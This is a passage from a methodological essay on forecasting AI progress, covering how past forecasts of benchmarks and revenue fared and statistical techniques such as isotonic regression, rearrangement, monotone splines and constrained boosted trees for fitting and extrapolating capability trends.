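Forecasters of AI progress have had much less time to build a track record. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year. Most of them were fairly junior and worked in or near AI. Epoch AI scored their forecasts.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
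|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
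| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two benchmarks have a second starting value because OpenAI announced results for its o3 model while the survey was under way.

The median forecast had the direction right in every row, but this is not evidence of skill in the five benchmark rows, because they track records, which cannot fall. The sizes of the predicted changes are more informative. Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low.

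The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecaster expected a gain of 27 points and the actual gain was 47. Epoch AI identified two likely causes from the few dozen respondents who explained their reasoning. Some ignored the trend in earlier scores and argued that the benchmark was hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because it would attract scrutiny. A directional prior would not have corrected the first group's error, because they already expected the score to rise and needed to know how fast.

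The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the question gave an outdated starting point. Its $4.7 billion total used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and by the end of that year the three companies were earning about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting point. That closes some of the gap, but actual growth was 4.8 times. Many respondents who gave reasons had extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, so on this question they did follow a trend, but growth sped up.

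The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' risk in several areas. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Forecasters mostly doubted that models could give real help to novices who wanted to make such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, though this covers only three questions.

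Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but were about equally accurate.

### Specialists, superforecasters and company leaders

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting geopolitical and economic questions. One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and AI specialists put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and specialists gave them about 25%.

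The institute found something similar in biology. In early 2025 it asked biosecurity specialists and superforecasters when an AI would match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most gave dates after 2030, but tests a few months later indicated that a model had already matched such a team.

Since then the institute has set up a panel to make such checks routine. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere make forecasts that are precise enough to be proved wrong. Because they forecast every month, we can see whether they change their numbers before or after the trend moves.

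Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that developments they predicted within six months took six to 18 months. Todd also underestimated progress, expecting in March 2025 that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, when they reached 94% by September.

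All these forecasts cover a single period in which AI improved faster than most people expected, so whoever forecast the fastest progress would look accurate. Company leaders may have understood the technology better, or they may have repeated what their investors wanted to hear and happened to be right. We can't tell which from one such period. But the period gives little support for assuming that the most accurate forecasters in politics will also be the most accurate about AI.

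The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions, which few publications do. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Whether a 48% hit rate is good depends on how bold the predictions were, which readers can't tell because the forecasts carry no probabilities. If the publishers had been 80% sure of each, their Brier score on the 56 clear outcomes would be 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time.

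### A direction that experts agreed on and got wrong

Discarding the directions experts disagree on doesn't correct a mistake they all make. In July 2025 METR published a trial of AI coding tools in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

All three groups METR asked expected AI tools to save time. The developers predicted a 24% saving, economists 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39% longer). Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20%.

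The unanimity rule in step 7 would have kept this direction, but step 3 might have caught the problem, because an expert asked to describe a programmer whom AI would slow down could well have described these developers. They had worked on their projects for about five years on average, the code was large and old, and the projects had strict standards that an AI tool was unlikely to know.

METR's later data suggest that the sign has since changed. In a follow-up with newer tools, reported in February 2026, developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR considered the data unreliable because a growing number of developers refused to work without AI or held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it. AI probably saved the most time on those missing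 tasks, so the true time saving is likely to be larger.

The experts in early 2025 were therefore wrong about the tools they were asked about, but probably right about the tools that came out within a year. Forecasters should record the date and the version of the technology with each direction an expert gives, and ask again when either is out of date.

### Nested questions

Forecasters now also put their questions to language models, which make some of the same mistakes as people. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built questions from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, and tested each of six models on the advances published after its training data ended. GPT-5.4 identified the technical approach behind an advance 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.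 It was right 49% of the time about whether an advance would happen at all, while answering "no" to every question would have been right 57% of the time. Many of those yes-or-no questions depend on a small change to the details of one finding, so they are harder than asking whether a field will progress. All six models also dated the advances too late on average, GPT-5.4 by more than nine months, and most of the human forecasts of AI were also too slow.

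Language models have another weakness that is easier to check, on nested questions, where one event includes another. If AI's time horizon passes 80 hours, it has also passed 40, so the probability of passing 80 cannot be higher than the probability of passing 40. The probabilities must therefore fall or stay level as the threshold rises. Similarly, an event cannot be more likely to happen by 2028 than by 2030. These monotone constraints follow from logic, so no evidence can overturn them, whereas evidence can overturn a directional prior about compute or costs.

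Asking for percentiles gets consistent answers with almost no extra effort. Cotra's January percentiles, for example, imply an 80% chance of passing 15 hours, a 50% chance of passing 24 and a 20% chance of passing 40. Answers tend to become inconsistent when someone asks about each threshold separately, perhaps weeks apart. Forecasting systems built on language models usually answer each question independently, so they have the same problem.

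The simplest repair is projection, which replaces a set of forecasts with the closest set that obeys the rules. If a system gives a 50% chance of passing 40 hours and a 60% chance of passing 80, the closest consistent pair by squared distance is 55% for both.

| Actual horizon | Squared error before (40 h, 80 h) | Squared error after (40 h, 80 h) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 | 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.61 |
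| 60 hours | 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.51 |
| 100 hours | 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.41 |

The total squared error drops a lot if the horizon ends up between the thresholds. Otherwise it drops by only 0.005, which disappears when the totals are rounded. Projection can never raise the total squared error when the rule is true, but it can make one of the forecasts worse. For example, if the horizon reaches 100 hours, lowering the 80-hour forecast from 60% to 55% made it less accurate.

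Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested this and several other repairs on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no forecasting questions. The original forecasts came from GPT-5.1 with access to news searches. For every question, another model wrote related questions about the opposite event, a list of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a nested chain of events. GPT-5.1 forecast these too. Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to read each set of questions, with GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning, and revise the probabilities. The training penalized squared error, broken rules and straying far from the original forecasts.

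| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of nesting |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts per question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model asked to reconcile the set | +4.0% | −100% |

Projection made the forecasts perfectly consistent but only slightly more accurate. The untrained model was equally consistent but made them less accurate, and someone who gives every threshold a 50% chance is also perfectly consistent. The accuracy gain from projection comes from all three kinds of rule together, so the share due to nesting is unknown. It may be small, since the original forecasts broke the nesting rule by a fairly small margin on average.

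The trained model lowered the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Some of that gain comes from having more forecasts, because the related questions give GPT-5.1 several more attempts at the same subject. Averaging ten forecasts has the same advantage, and the trained model's score is about 3% lower than with averaging. Most of the remaining gain depends on the reasoning. When Yuan and colleagues removed the reasoning and showed the model only the questions and probabilities, the improvement shrank to 2.7%, about the same as with projection.

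A person reconciling experts' forecasts can go back to the experts' reasons. If one expert gives 50% for 40 hours and another gives 60% for 80 hours, averaging both to 55% makes the numbers consistent. But asking why they differ might reveal that the second expert had seen a newer model's results, in which case both probabilities should go up.

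## Fitting a curve that must rise or fall

Projection, which made nested forecasts consistent, also works on measurements. A forecaster who expects success rates to fall as tasks get longer can replace the measured rates with the closest set of rates that falls. Other methods that impose a direction differ mainly in what else the forecaster has to assume. Fitting a straight line with a slope of fixed sign requires strong assumptions about the curve's shape, while pooling rates or using decision trees requires very few.

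### A slope with a fixed sign

A forecaster who believes that a trend does not fall can fit the line y = a + b·x with b restricted to zero or more. If ordinary least squares gives a b that is zero or positive, the restriction changes nothing. If it gives a negative b, the best permitted slope is zero, because the squared error keeps growing as b moves away from its least-squares value. The fit is then a flat line at the average of y. For the six invented models whose pooled slope was −1.8 points per doubling of compute, that line is at 48, which is also what isotonic regression gave.

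With several drivers, a forecaster who changes one negative slope to zero also has to refit the other slopes under the restriction, because the original least-squares fit estimated them jointly with the negative one.

Requiring the fitted slope to be zero or higher makes estimates less noisy but biased. Suppose the true slope is zero and the unrestricted estimates scatter around it with standard error s. The restriction changes the negative half of them to zero, the correct value, which halves the mean squared error. But the average estimate is then about 0.4s too high. If the true slope is negative, the restricted estimate will be wrong however much data there is.

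METR's logistic success curves are fits of this kind. Fithian writes them with a slope that must be positive.

### Pooling by hand

Isotonic regression assumes the direction of a trend but doesn't require it to follow a straight line. Suppose an AI attempts tasks grouped by length into six bins, with the same number of runs in each. The last column gives its true success rates, which would be unknown in practice.

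| Task length (minutes) | Measured | Pooled | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.825 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.825 | 0.75 |
| 64 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The measured rates break the falling order twice. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm starts with the shortest tasks and moves right until it reaches a pair in the wrong order, here 0.80 and 0.85. It replaces both with their average, 0.825, and checks that the value to the left is still at least as high. It then replaces both 0.40 and 0.50 with 0.45.

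The backward check is needed because fixing one violation can create another. Suppose the curve must fall and the rates are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.90. Averaging the last two gives 0.75, which is above 0.70, so all three must be averaged to 0.733. Guntuboyina and Sen (2017) note in *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression* that a good implementation takes time proportional to the number of points, and that the forecaster has no settings to tune. The data determine how many levels the curve has and where they start.

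If the bins contain different numbers of runs, each bin's rate has to be weighted by its number of runs. For example, 8 successes in 10 runs and 34 in 40 pool to 42 in 50, or 0.84. The same procedure works for pass/fail data because the pooled rates are also the falling curve that makes the observed passes and failures most likely (Yang and Barber, 2017, *Contraction and uniform convergence of isotonic regression*).

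The measured rates have a total squared error of 0.0325 against the true rates. Pooling cuts it to 0.01125, about a third of that. But if the measured rates were the true rates, and the two rises were real, the measured rates would have no error and pooling would add an error of 0.00625.

### Why pooling helps when the direction is right

The six rates form one point in six-dimensional space. The sequences that never rise form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them also never rises. Pooling finds the member of this set closest to the data, so it is a projection.

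Call the data y, the pooled fit ŷ and the truth θ, and suppose θ is in the set. The three points form a triangle, and its angle at ŷ cannot be smaller than 90 degrees. If it were, a small step from ŷ toward θ would stay inside the set and get closer to y, so ŷ would not have been the closest point. The side opposite that angle, from the data to the truth, must therefore be the longest:

|y − θ|² ≥ |y − ŷ|² + |ŷ − θ|²

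In the example, 0.0325 is more than 0.00625 + 0.01125. Pooling moved the data by 0.00625 in squared distance, so the inequality implies that it reduced the squared error by at least that much. A forecaster can compute this minimum without knowing the true rates, but it holds only if they fall.

As with the nested forecasts, the guarantee covers the total squared error, not the error in each bin. Yang and Barber prove that pooling also cannot increase the sum of the absolute errors or the largest single error. Their proof uses the fact that replacing two neighbouring values with their average never increases any of these measures of distance.

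If the true curve rises in places, more data won't correct a fit that is only allowed to fall. *Iterative Isotonic Regression* (2013) shows that the fit converges on the falling curve closest to the truth. Yang and Barber show that this curve is within 5 points of the truth everywhere if no later value of the true curve exceeds an earlier one by more than 5 points.

With few runs, pooling can help even when the assumed direction is wrong. Suppose success really rises from 80% to 85% between two neighbouring bins. Under a normal approximation, pooling gives a smaller expected error than the measured rates until there are about 80 runs in each bin, because the noise in the measured rates is larger than the error that pooling introduces. If success really rises from 40% to 50%, the measured rates become better at about 35 runs in each bin.

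### Sorting instead of pooling

An even simpler way to make a curve fall is to sort its values from highest to lowest. Sorting the measured rates gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.80, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the squared error against the true values in the table drops to 0.0025.

Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2008), in *Improving Point and Interval Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement*, prove that if the true curve is monotone in the assumed direction, sorting an estimate's values in that direction never increases its error, whether measured by squares, absolute values or the largest gap. The result holds at any sample size and for any method of producing the original estimate, so a forecaster can apply it to a curve from someone else's model.

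The reason is easy to check for two points. Let v and v′ be estimates in the wrong order, with v the larger, and let t and t′ be the true values, with t′ at least as large as t. Swapping the estimates changes the total squared error by

−2 · (v − v′) · (t′ − t)

which cannot be positive. For the second and third bins this is −2 × 0.05 × 0.10 = −0.01, and the pair's squared error indeed goes from 0.0125 to 0.0025.

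Sorting keeps all the original values but reorders them, while pooling keeps only the averages. Which method does better depends on how steep the true curve is. The following table gives the total squared error for three possible true curves.

| Truth | Measured | Pooled | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep (the true rates above) | 0.0325 | 0.01125 | 0.0025 |
| Level steps (equal to the pooled rates) | 0.00625 | 0 | 0.00625 |
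| Not falling (equal to the measured rates) | 0 | 0.00625 | 0.025 |

The last row is a reason to prefer pooling when the direction is in doubt. Sorting moves each value in a reversed pair twice as far as pooling does, so its squared error is four times as large if the reversal is real. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest choosing between the two methods based on how steep one believes the curve is, or averaging the two curves. Sorting also needs evenly spaced points, so bins of unequal width need extra care.

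The gain depends mostly on how bad the original estimate was. Chernozhukov and colleagues ran simulations modelled on the heights and ages of 533 American males aged 2 to 20. Sine and cosine curves fit such data badly and produced many false declines. Sorting cut their root-mean-square error to 35% of its original size, pooling cut it to 45%, and averaging the two cut it to 30%. A kernel estimate, which is a moving average, was much better to start with, and its error was still 98% of its original size after sorting and 99% after pooling.

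Sorting also helps with uncertainty bands. Sorting the lower limits and the upper limits separately never makes a band wider overall, and if the true curve is monotone, the sorted band contains it at least as often as the original did.

### How slowly the error shrinks

A fit that assumes only a direction needs a lot of data. For a straight line, the typical error shrinks with the number of observations n as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as much data. For isotonic regression, the rate is usually n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much. Assuming a convex curve gives an intermediate rate of n^(−2/5).

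Guntuboyina and Sen give the exact form for evenly spaced observations. At a point where the true curve has slope f′, the error of the fit is approximately

n^(−1/3) · (4σ²·|f′|)^(1/3) · C

where σ² is the variance of the noise and C is a random quantity that follows Chernoff's distribution, with about 95% of its values between −1 and 1. Suppose the success rate is near 50%, so that σ² is 0.25, and falls at a rate that would take it from 1 to 0 over the whole range of (logarithmic) task lengths. The middle factor is then 1, and the 95% margin is about 10 percentage points with 1,000 runs and 5 points with 8,000.

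METR's suite has 228 tasks and an AI typically attempts each one eight times, but those runs aren't independent. Fithian calculated that if they were, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. If repeated attempts at a task always had the same result, the 228 tasks would count as only 228 observations, with a margin of about 16 points. The true margin is between that and the margin for independent runs.

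The error shrinks much faster where the true curve is flat. If the curve consists of a few level steps, the error shrinks nearly as fast as it does for a straight line, because pooling then averages over long stretches of data.

### Level steps and the last point

A pooled curve is a staircase, which makes it hard to read off a time horizon. In the example, success drops from 0.825 at 16 minutes to 0.45 at 64, so the 50% horizon is somewhere between those lengths. A straight line between the two points, with task length on a logarithmic scale, gives about 53 minutes but adds an assumption about the curve's shape. If a level step were at exactly 0.5, every task length along it would be an equally good horizon. Fithian therefore assumes that success curves fall strictly, with no level stretches.

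The staircase also stops at the last point. The AI succeeds on 10% of tasks that take 1,024 minutes, and for longer tasks the assumption implies only that its success rate is between 0 and 10%. Similarly, isotonic regression on a series of time horizons implies that the next horizon will be at least as long as the last fitted one, but doesn't estimate how much longer. Software usually extends the last level, which turns a bound into a forecast of no change.

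Even the bound is too high on average if the true curve has levelled off, because the last value of a rising fit is the largest of all the averages that end at the last point (the last measurement alone, the average of the last two, and so on). It can therefore never be below the last measurement. With two equally noisy measurements of a quantity that hasn't changed, the last fitted value is on average 0.28 standard deviations of the measurement noise above the truth. The projection guarantee still holds for the whole curve, but forecasters care most about its end.

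### Confidence intervals and the bootstrap

Analysts usually get a confidence interval for a complicated fit by bootstrapping. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, refit the curve, and repeat this hundreds of times. The spread of the refitted curves is an estimate of the uncertainty in the original fit.

Bootstrapping in this way fails for isotonic regression. The error depends on the slope of the true curve, as the formula above shows, but the fitted curve is a staircase, whose slope is zero on each step and undefined at each jump. Resampling from the data, or from the pooled fit plus its residuals, reproduces this staircase, so the distribution of the refits remains wrong however large the sample. *Bootstrapping the Grenander estimator* (2008) proves a version of this for a closely related problem, estimating a probability density that can only fall.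 *Bootstrap-Assisted Inference for Generalized Grenander-type Estimators* (2023) attributes the failure solely to the roughness of the curve from which the bootstrap samples.

There are several repairs:

- The smoothed bootstrap turns the staircase into a smooth curve with a moving weighted average, which preserves the direction. The analyst adds resampled residuals to the smooth curve, pools the result and records how far the new fit is from the smooth curve at the point of interest.
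- A related correction keeps the ordinary resampling but adds an estimate of the slope at that point. *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Asymptotics* (2017) notes that standard methods can supply one.
- Subsampling draws, without replacement, datasets much smaller than the original and rescales the spread.
- The likelihood-ratio method needs no slope. To test whether success at 64 minutes could be 60%, the analyst refits the curve under the extra condition that it passes through 60% there, and measures how much the squared error rises. The interval contains every value for which the rise is small enough.
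- Tran, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generative modeling for the bootstrap*, train a generative model on the data and resample from that. They show that this is valid for isotonic regression with flow models, which turn random noise into synthetic data through reversible steps. Generative adversarial networks lack a comparable guarantee.

For a few hundred tasks, the likelihood-ratio method is probably the best choice because it has no smoothing to tune. A generative model seems excessive for data with one driver.

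Yang and Barber give a formula that needs no resampling. It produces a band that contains the whole true curve with at least the stated probability at any sample size, provided that the curve is monotone and the noise is independent. But the band is wide, and with 1,000 pass/fail runs and 95% confidence, the margin on an average over 500 neighbouring runs is still 26 points.

METR also uses a bootstrap, resampling families of tasks, then tasks, then attempts. This problem doesn't affect it, because METR fits a smooth two-parameter logistic curve to each resample. The problem would arise if someone replaced the logistic curve with a pooled one and kept the rest of METR's procedure.

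### Monotone splines

A spline is a curve made of polynomial pieces that join at chosen points called knots. To make one that only rises, the forecaster builds it from basis functions that each rise from 0 to 1 and gives none of them a negative weight:

f(x) = w₀ + w₁·I₁(x) + w₂·I₂(x) + …, with w₁, w₂, … ≥ 0

A sum of rising curves with non-negative weights must rise. James Ramsay introduced the standard version of this method, I-splines, in 1988. Subtracting the sum instead gives a falling curve.

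The simplest basis function is a straight ramp, which is flat at 0, climbs to 1 between two knots and stays there. We can fit the six measured success rates with two ramps on a logarithmic scale, one from 1 to 16 minutes and one from 16 to 1,024. Least squares gives a starting level of 0.926, a fall of 0.158 over the first ramp and a fall of 0.624 over the second. The fitted rates are 0.926, 0.847, 0.768, 0.561, 0.353 and 0.145.

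The ramps' squared error against the truth is 0.0088, slightly lower than the 0.01125 from pooling. The improvement came from assuming that the curve has only one bend, not from assuming its direction, because both weights came out positive anyway. The estimated horizon is about 96 minutes for the ramps and between 16 and 64 minutes for the pooled curve. The true horizon in the example is 64 minutes.

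More knots let the curve follow the data more closely, and with a ramp between every pair of neighbouring bins the fit at the six points would be the same as pooling. Then the constraint would matter again. Fithian uses four interior knots and one spline for all 26 AIs:

log-odds of success = α − β · f(log₂ t), with β > 0

Here t is the human time for a task, α is the AI's ability, and f is a smooth I-spline that converts human time into difficulty. The two directional assumptions are that f rises with human time and that β is positive. Because doubling f and halving β would give identical predictions, Fithian fixes the value of f at the shortest and longest tasks. All the AIs share one f, so its shape depends on every AI's runs, and no single AI's noisy results can change it much. In March 2026, METR instead tried pooled curves and a 15-knot monotone spline fitted separately for each AI.

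A forecaster can also impose the direction after smoothing, by fitting an ordinary spline and then sorting or pooling its values. In the height simulations, sorting an ordinary spline's values cut its root-mean-square error by 7%, while requiring the spline to rise during fitting cut the error by only 1%.

### Monotone boosted trees

When there are many drivers, choosing basis functions for each becomes tedious, so forecasters often use decision trees instead. A tree splits the data with yes-or-no questions ("was training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP?") and predicts one number for each final group, or leaf. Boosting adds up hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the remaining errors of the trees before it. A sum of rising functions also rises, so constraining every tree to follow the assumed direction is enough to make the whole model follow it.

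Checking each split of a decision tree on its own does not guarantee that the tree's predictions move in the required direction. Suppose a tree predicts an AI's score from its compute and from whether it is a reasoning model, and the predicted score must not fall as compute rises. The tree first splits on compute and predicts 120 for small runs and 140 for large ones, which is in the right order. It then splits the small runs by model type and predicts 110 for ordinary models and 150 for reasoning models. A check on compute splits allows this second split because it isn't on compute, but the tree now predicts 150 for a reasoning model with a small run and 140 for one with a large run.

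The remedy is to pass limits down the tree. After each such split, LightGBM, a popular boosting library, used to take the midpoint of the two predictions, here 130, and require predictions on the small-run side to be no higher and those on the large-run side to be no lower. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (2020) argues that this is stricter than necessary and instead caps the small-run side at 140, the current prediction for large runs. Suppose a later split would give reasoning models with small runs a prediction of 138. The midpoint rule would cut it to 130, while the new rule keeps it and raises the minimum for the matching large-run leaves to 138.

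The user only has to specify the directions. In XGBoost, another boosting library, the setting (1, −1) makes predictions rise with the first variable and fall with the second. Scikit-learn's *Monotonic Constraints* shows, in an example with artificial data, that the constrained model follows the general trend but not local wiggles, whether or not they are random. *What's the Price of Monotonicity* (2025) notes that three widely used boosting libraries accept such constraints only for numeric variables, since categories have no natural order.

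The constraint holds all the other variables in the model fixed, so it expresses the all-else-equal claim about compute. For the six invented models, a tree that can split on both year and compute can recover the gain within each year that the pooled fit flattened. If year is missing from the data, the tree flattens that gain too.

The same variable can have opposite directions in different parts of a model. *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods* (Buckmann and Potjagailo, 2025) describes a model of UK inflation that adds up separate blocks of trees for demand and supply. Lower unemployment must go with higher inflation in the demand block and lower inflation in the supply block. A forecaster could treat chip prices similarly, with one block for falling manufacturing costs and another for scarcity.

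The predictions from trees form steps, like pooled rates, and stay level beyond the data. *ParamBoost* (2026) replaces the steps with pieces of cubic curves and restricts each addition so that the slope of the total keeps the required sign. Trees also need many observations. METR's table of runs is large enough, with roughly 47,000 rows covering 26 AIs, 228 tasks and about eight attempts at each, but a series of 26 time horizons is too short, and a line or a pooled curve suits it better.

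Neural networks can also be restricted to curves that only rise or only fall. Buckmann and Potjagailo distinguish network designs that guarantee the direction from training that penalizes violations. The penalty works with any network but doesn't rule out violations, so someone still has to check the trained network for them.

### Priors that allow the wrong sign

A Bayesian forecaster who wants to allow a small chance that the trend runs opposite to the expected direction commonly gives the slope a normal prior with a positive mean. For example, a prior with mean 3 and standard deviation 1.8 puts about 5% of its weight below zero. But it also makes a slope above 7 very unlikely, even though the forecaster may have no opinion about how steep the trend is.

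To assume only a direction, give 95% probability to a rising slope and 5% to a falling one, and spread the possible sizes widely and equally on both sides. Let z be the estimated slope divided by its standard error. After seeing the data, the odds that the slope is really rising are approximately

(0.95 / 0.05) · Φ(z) / Φ(−z)

with Φ as in the random-walk formula for costs. The table gives the resulting chance that the slope is falling.

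| Estimated slope, in standard errors | Prior chance of falling 50% | 5% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 16% | 1% | 0% |
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| −1 | 84% | 22% | 0% |
| −2 | 98% | 69% | 0% |
| −3 | 99.9% | 97% | 0% |

With the 5% prior, an estimate one standard error in the wrong direction barely changes the forecast, but an estimate three standard errors in the wrong direction is enough to conclude that the trend runs the other way. The last column shows the hard constraint, under which no amount of data can change the assumed direction.

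These figures depend on the standard error being right. AI models that share training methods, data or benchmark tasks tend to have correlated errors, so a regression that treats them as independent gives a standard error that is too small. If the true standard error is twice as large, an estimate that seemed to be two standard errors below zero is only one below, and the chance that the slope is negative is 22% instead of 69%.

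## Choosing the curve's shape beyond the data

Past the last data point, a directional prior limits the forecast on only one side, so the forecast also depends on the shape assumed for the curve. Suppose a capability index is 100, 120 and 135 for models trained with 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, and a forecaster wants the score at 10²⁷. If the only assumption is that the curve never falls, the score is at least 135, with no upper limit. If the curve is also concave, each tenfold increase in compute adds no more than the one before. The last increase added 15 points, so the score is between 135 and 150. If the curve is instead convex from 10²⁵ onward, the score is at least 150.

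| Assumption | Score at 10²⁷ | Score at 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Only rises | 135 or more | 135 or more |
| Rises and is concave | 135 to 150 | 135 to 165 |
| Convex from the last interval on | 150 or more | 165 or more |

The concave and convex ranges share only the values 150 and 165, which lie on a straight line through the last two points. Forecasts of 140 and 190 for 10²⁷ are each consistent with the data and the directional prior.

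The three scores look concave because the gains shrink from 20 points to 15. But if the measurement error in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between the two gains has a standard deviation of 4.9, so noise alone could easily produce a 5-point shrinkage. The same error gives the limits standard deviations of about 4.5 points at 10²⁷ and 7.2 at 10²⁸.

Curvature also depends on the axes. A curve of progress against compute gives dates only when combined with a forecast of compute, and if compute grew more slowly, progress over time would flatten even if the curve stayed the same. The vertical axis of METR's chart, task length, can also change the shape. Fithian found that tasks get only slightly harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so an AI lineage whose ability rose steadily would show a burst of growth across that range and then a slowdown.

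### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. One curve was a straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a third was a line with a break at a date estimated from the data. The other five were smooth curves that speed up. The fastest of these was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

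Epoch AI tested the curves with an expanding window. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, scored the curve's predictions of later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the prediction error over the next six months. The cutoffs started in January 2024 for the time horizon and in June 2024 for the index. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, for example using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and its broad conclusions held in all four.

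Progress on three measures had sped up since 2023, and the pair of lines predicted best across those three. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. This may be because developers have not trained models to work under the benchmark's tight limits, but there was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

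This result calls for caution for two reasons. Epoch AI required its five smooth curves to be straight or convex, so none could level off, and only the curves made of straight lines could show a slowdown. The winning pair also benefits from hindsight. Nobody could have drawn a line for reasoning models in June 2024, because OpenAI released its first one, o1-preview, that September.

The choice between a break and a smooth acceleration greatly affects later forecasts. For example, an invented index scores 100, 105, 110, 125 and 140 in successive years, rising 5 points a year and then 15. A single quadratic curve also passes within 2 points of every score. Two years after the last score, continuing the rise of 15 points a year gives 170, while the quadratic gives 186. After four years, they give 200 and 249.

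Newer scores are above Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models. The line reaches about 168 in mid-November 2026. That month's record was 174, which the line would reach about five months later. Records tend to be too high, but this is at least a hint that the trend has steepened again.

### Four shapes that fit the same data

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted METR's task results with four assumptions about how AI ability grows over time. The statistical model resembles those used for school exams and lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. With a linear rise in ability, the time horizon grows exponentially; the quadratic curve speeds up, the power law can do either, and the saturating curve approaches a ceiling.

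All four models fit the data about equally well, and they also do about equally well at predicting observations left out of the fit. But their forecasts of when AI will reach horizons of one month and 125 years are very different.

| Shape | Mean date for one month | Mean date for 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
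| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | None |

The linear and quadratic dates are 10 months apart for the first threshold and 31 months apart for the second. Going from one month to 125 years takes about 10.6 doublings. Each doubling takes 4.3 months under the linear model, while the quadratic curve completes all of them in 25 months, or about 2.4 months per doubling on average.

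Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on some date, but the estimated date barely moved from its prior because the data contained almost no information about it. The power law allowed growth either slower or faster than exponential, and its estimate favored growth at least as fast as exponential.

A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over that whole period. Moss then refitted the curves to all the data but still could not distinguish between their shapes. The older models also introduced a kink that is hard to fit with a single smooth curve, which is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that two lines fit best.

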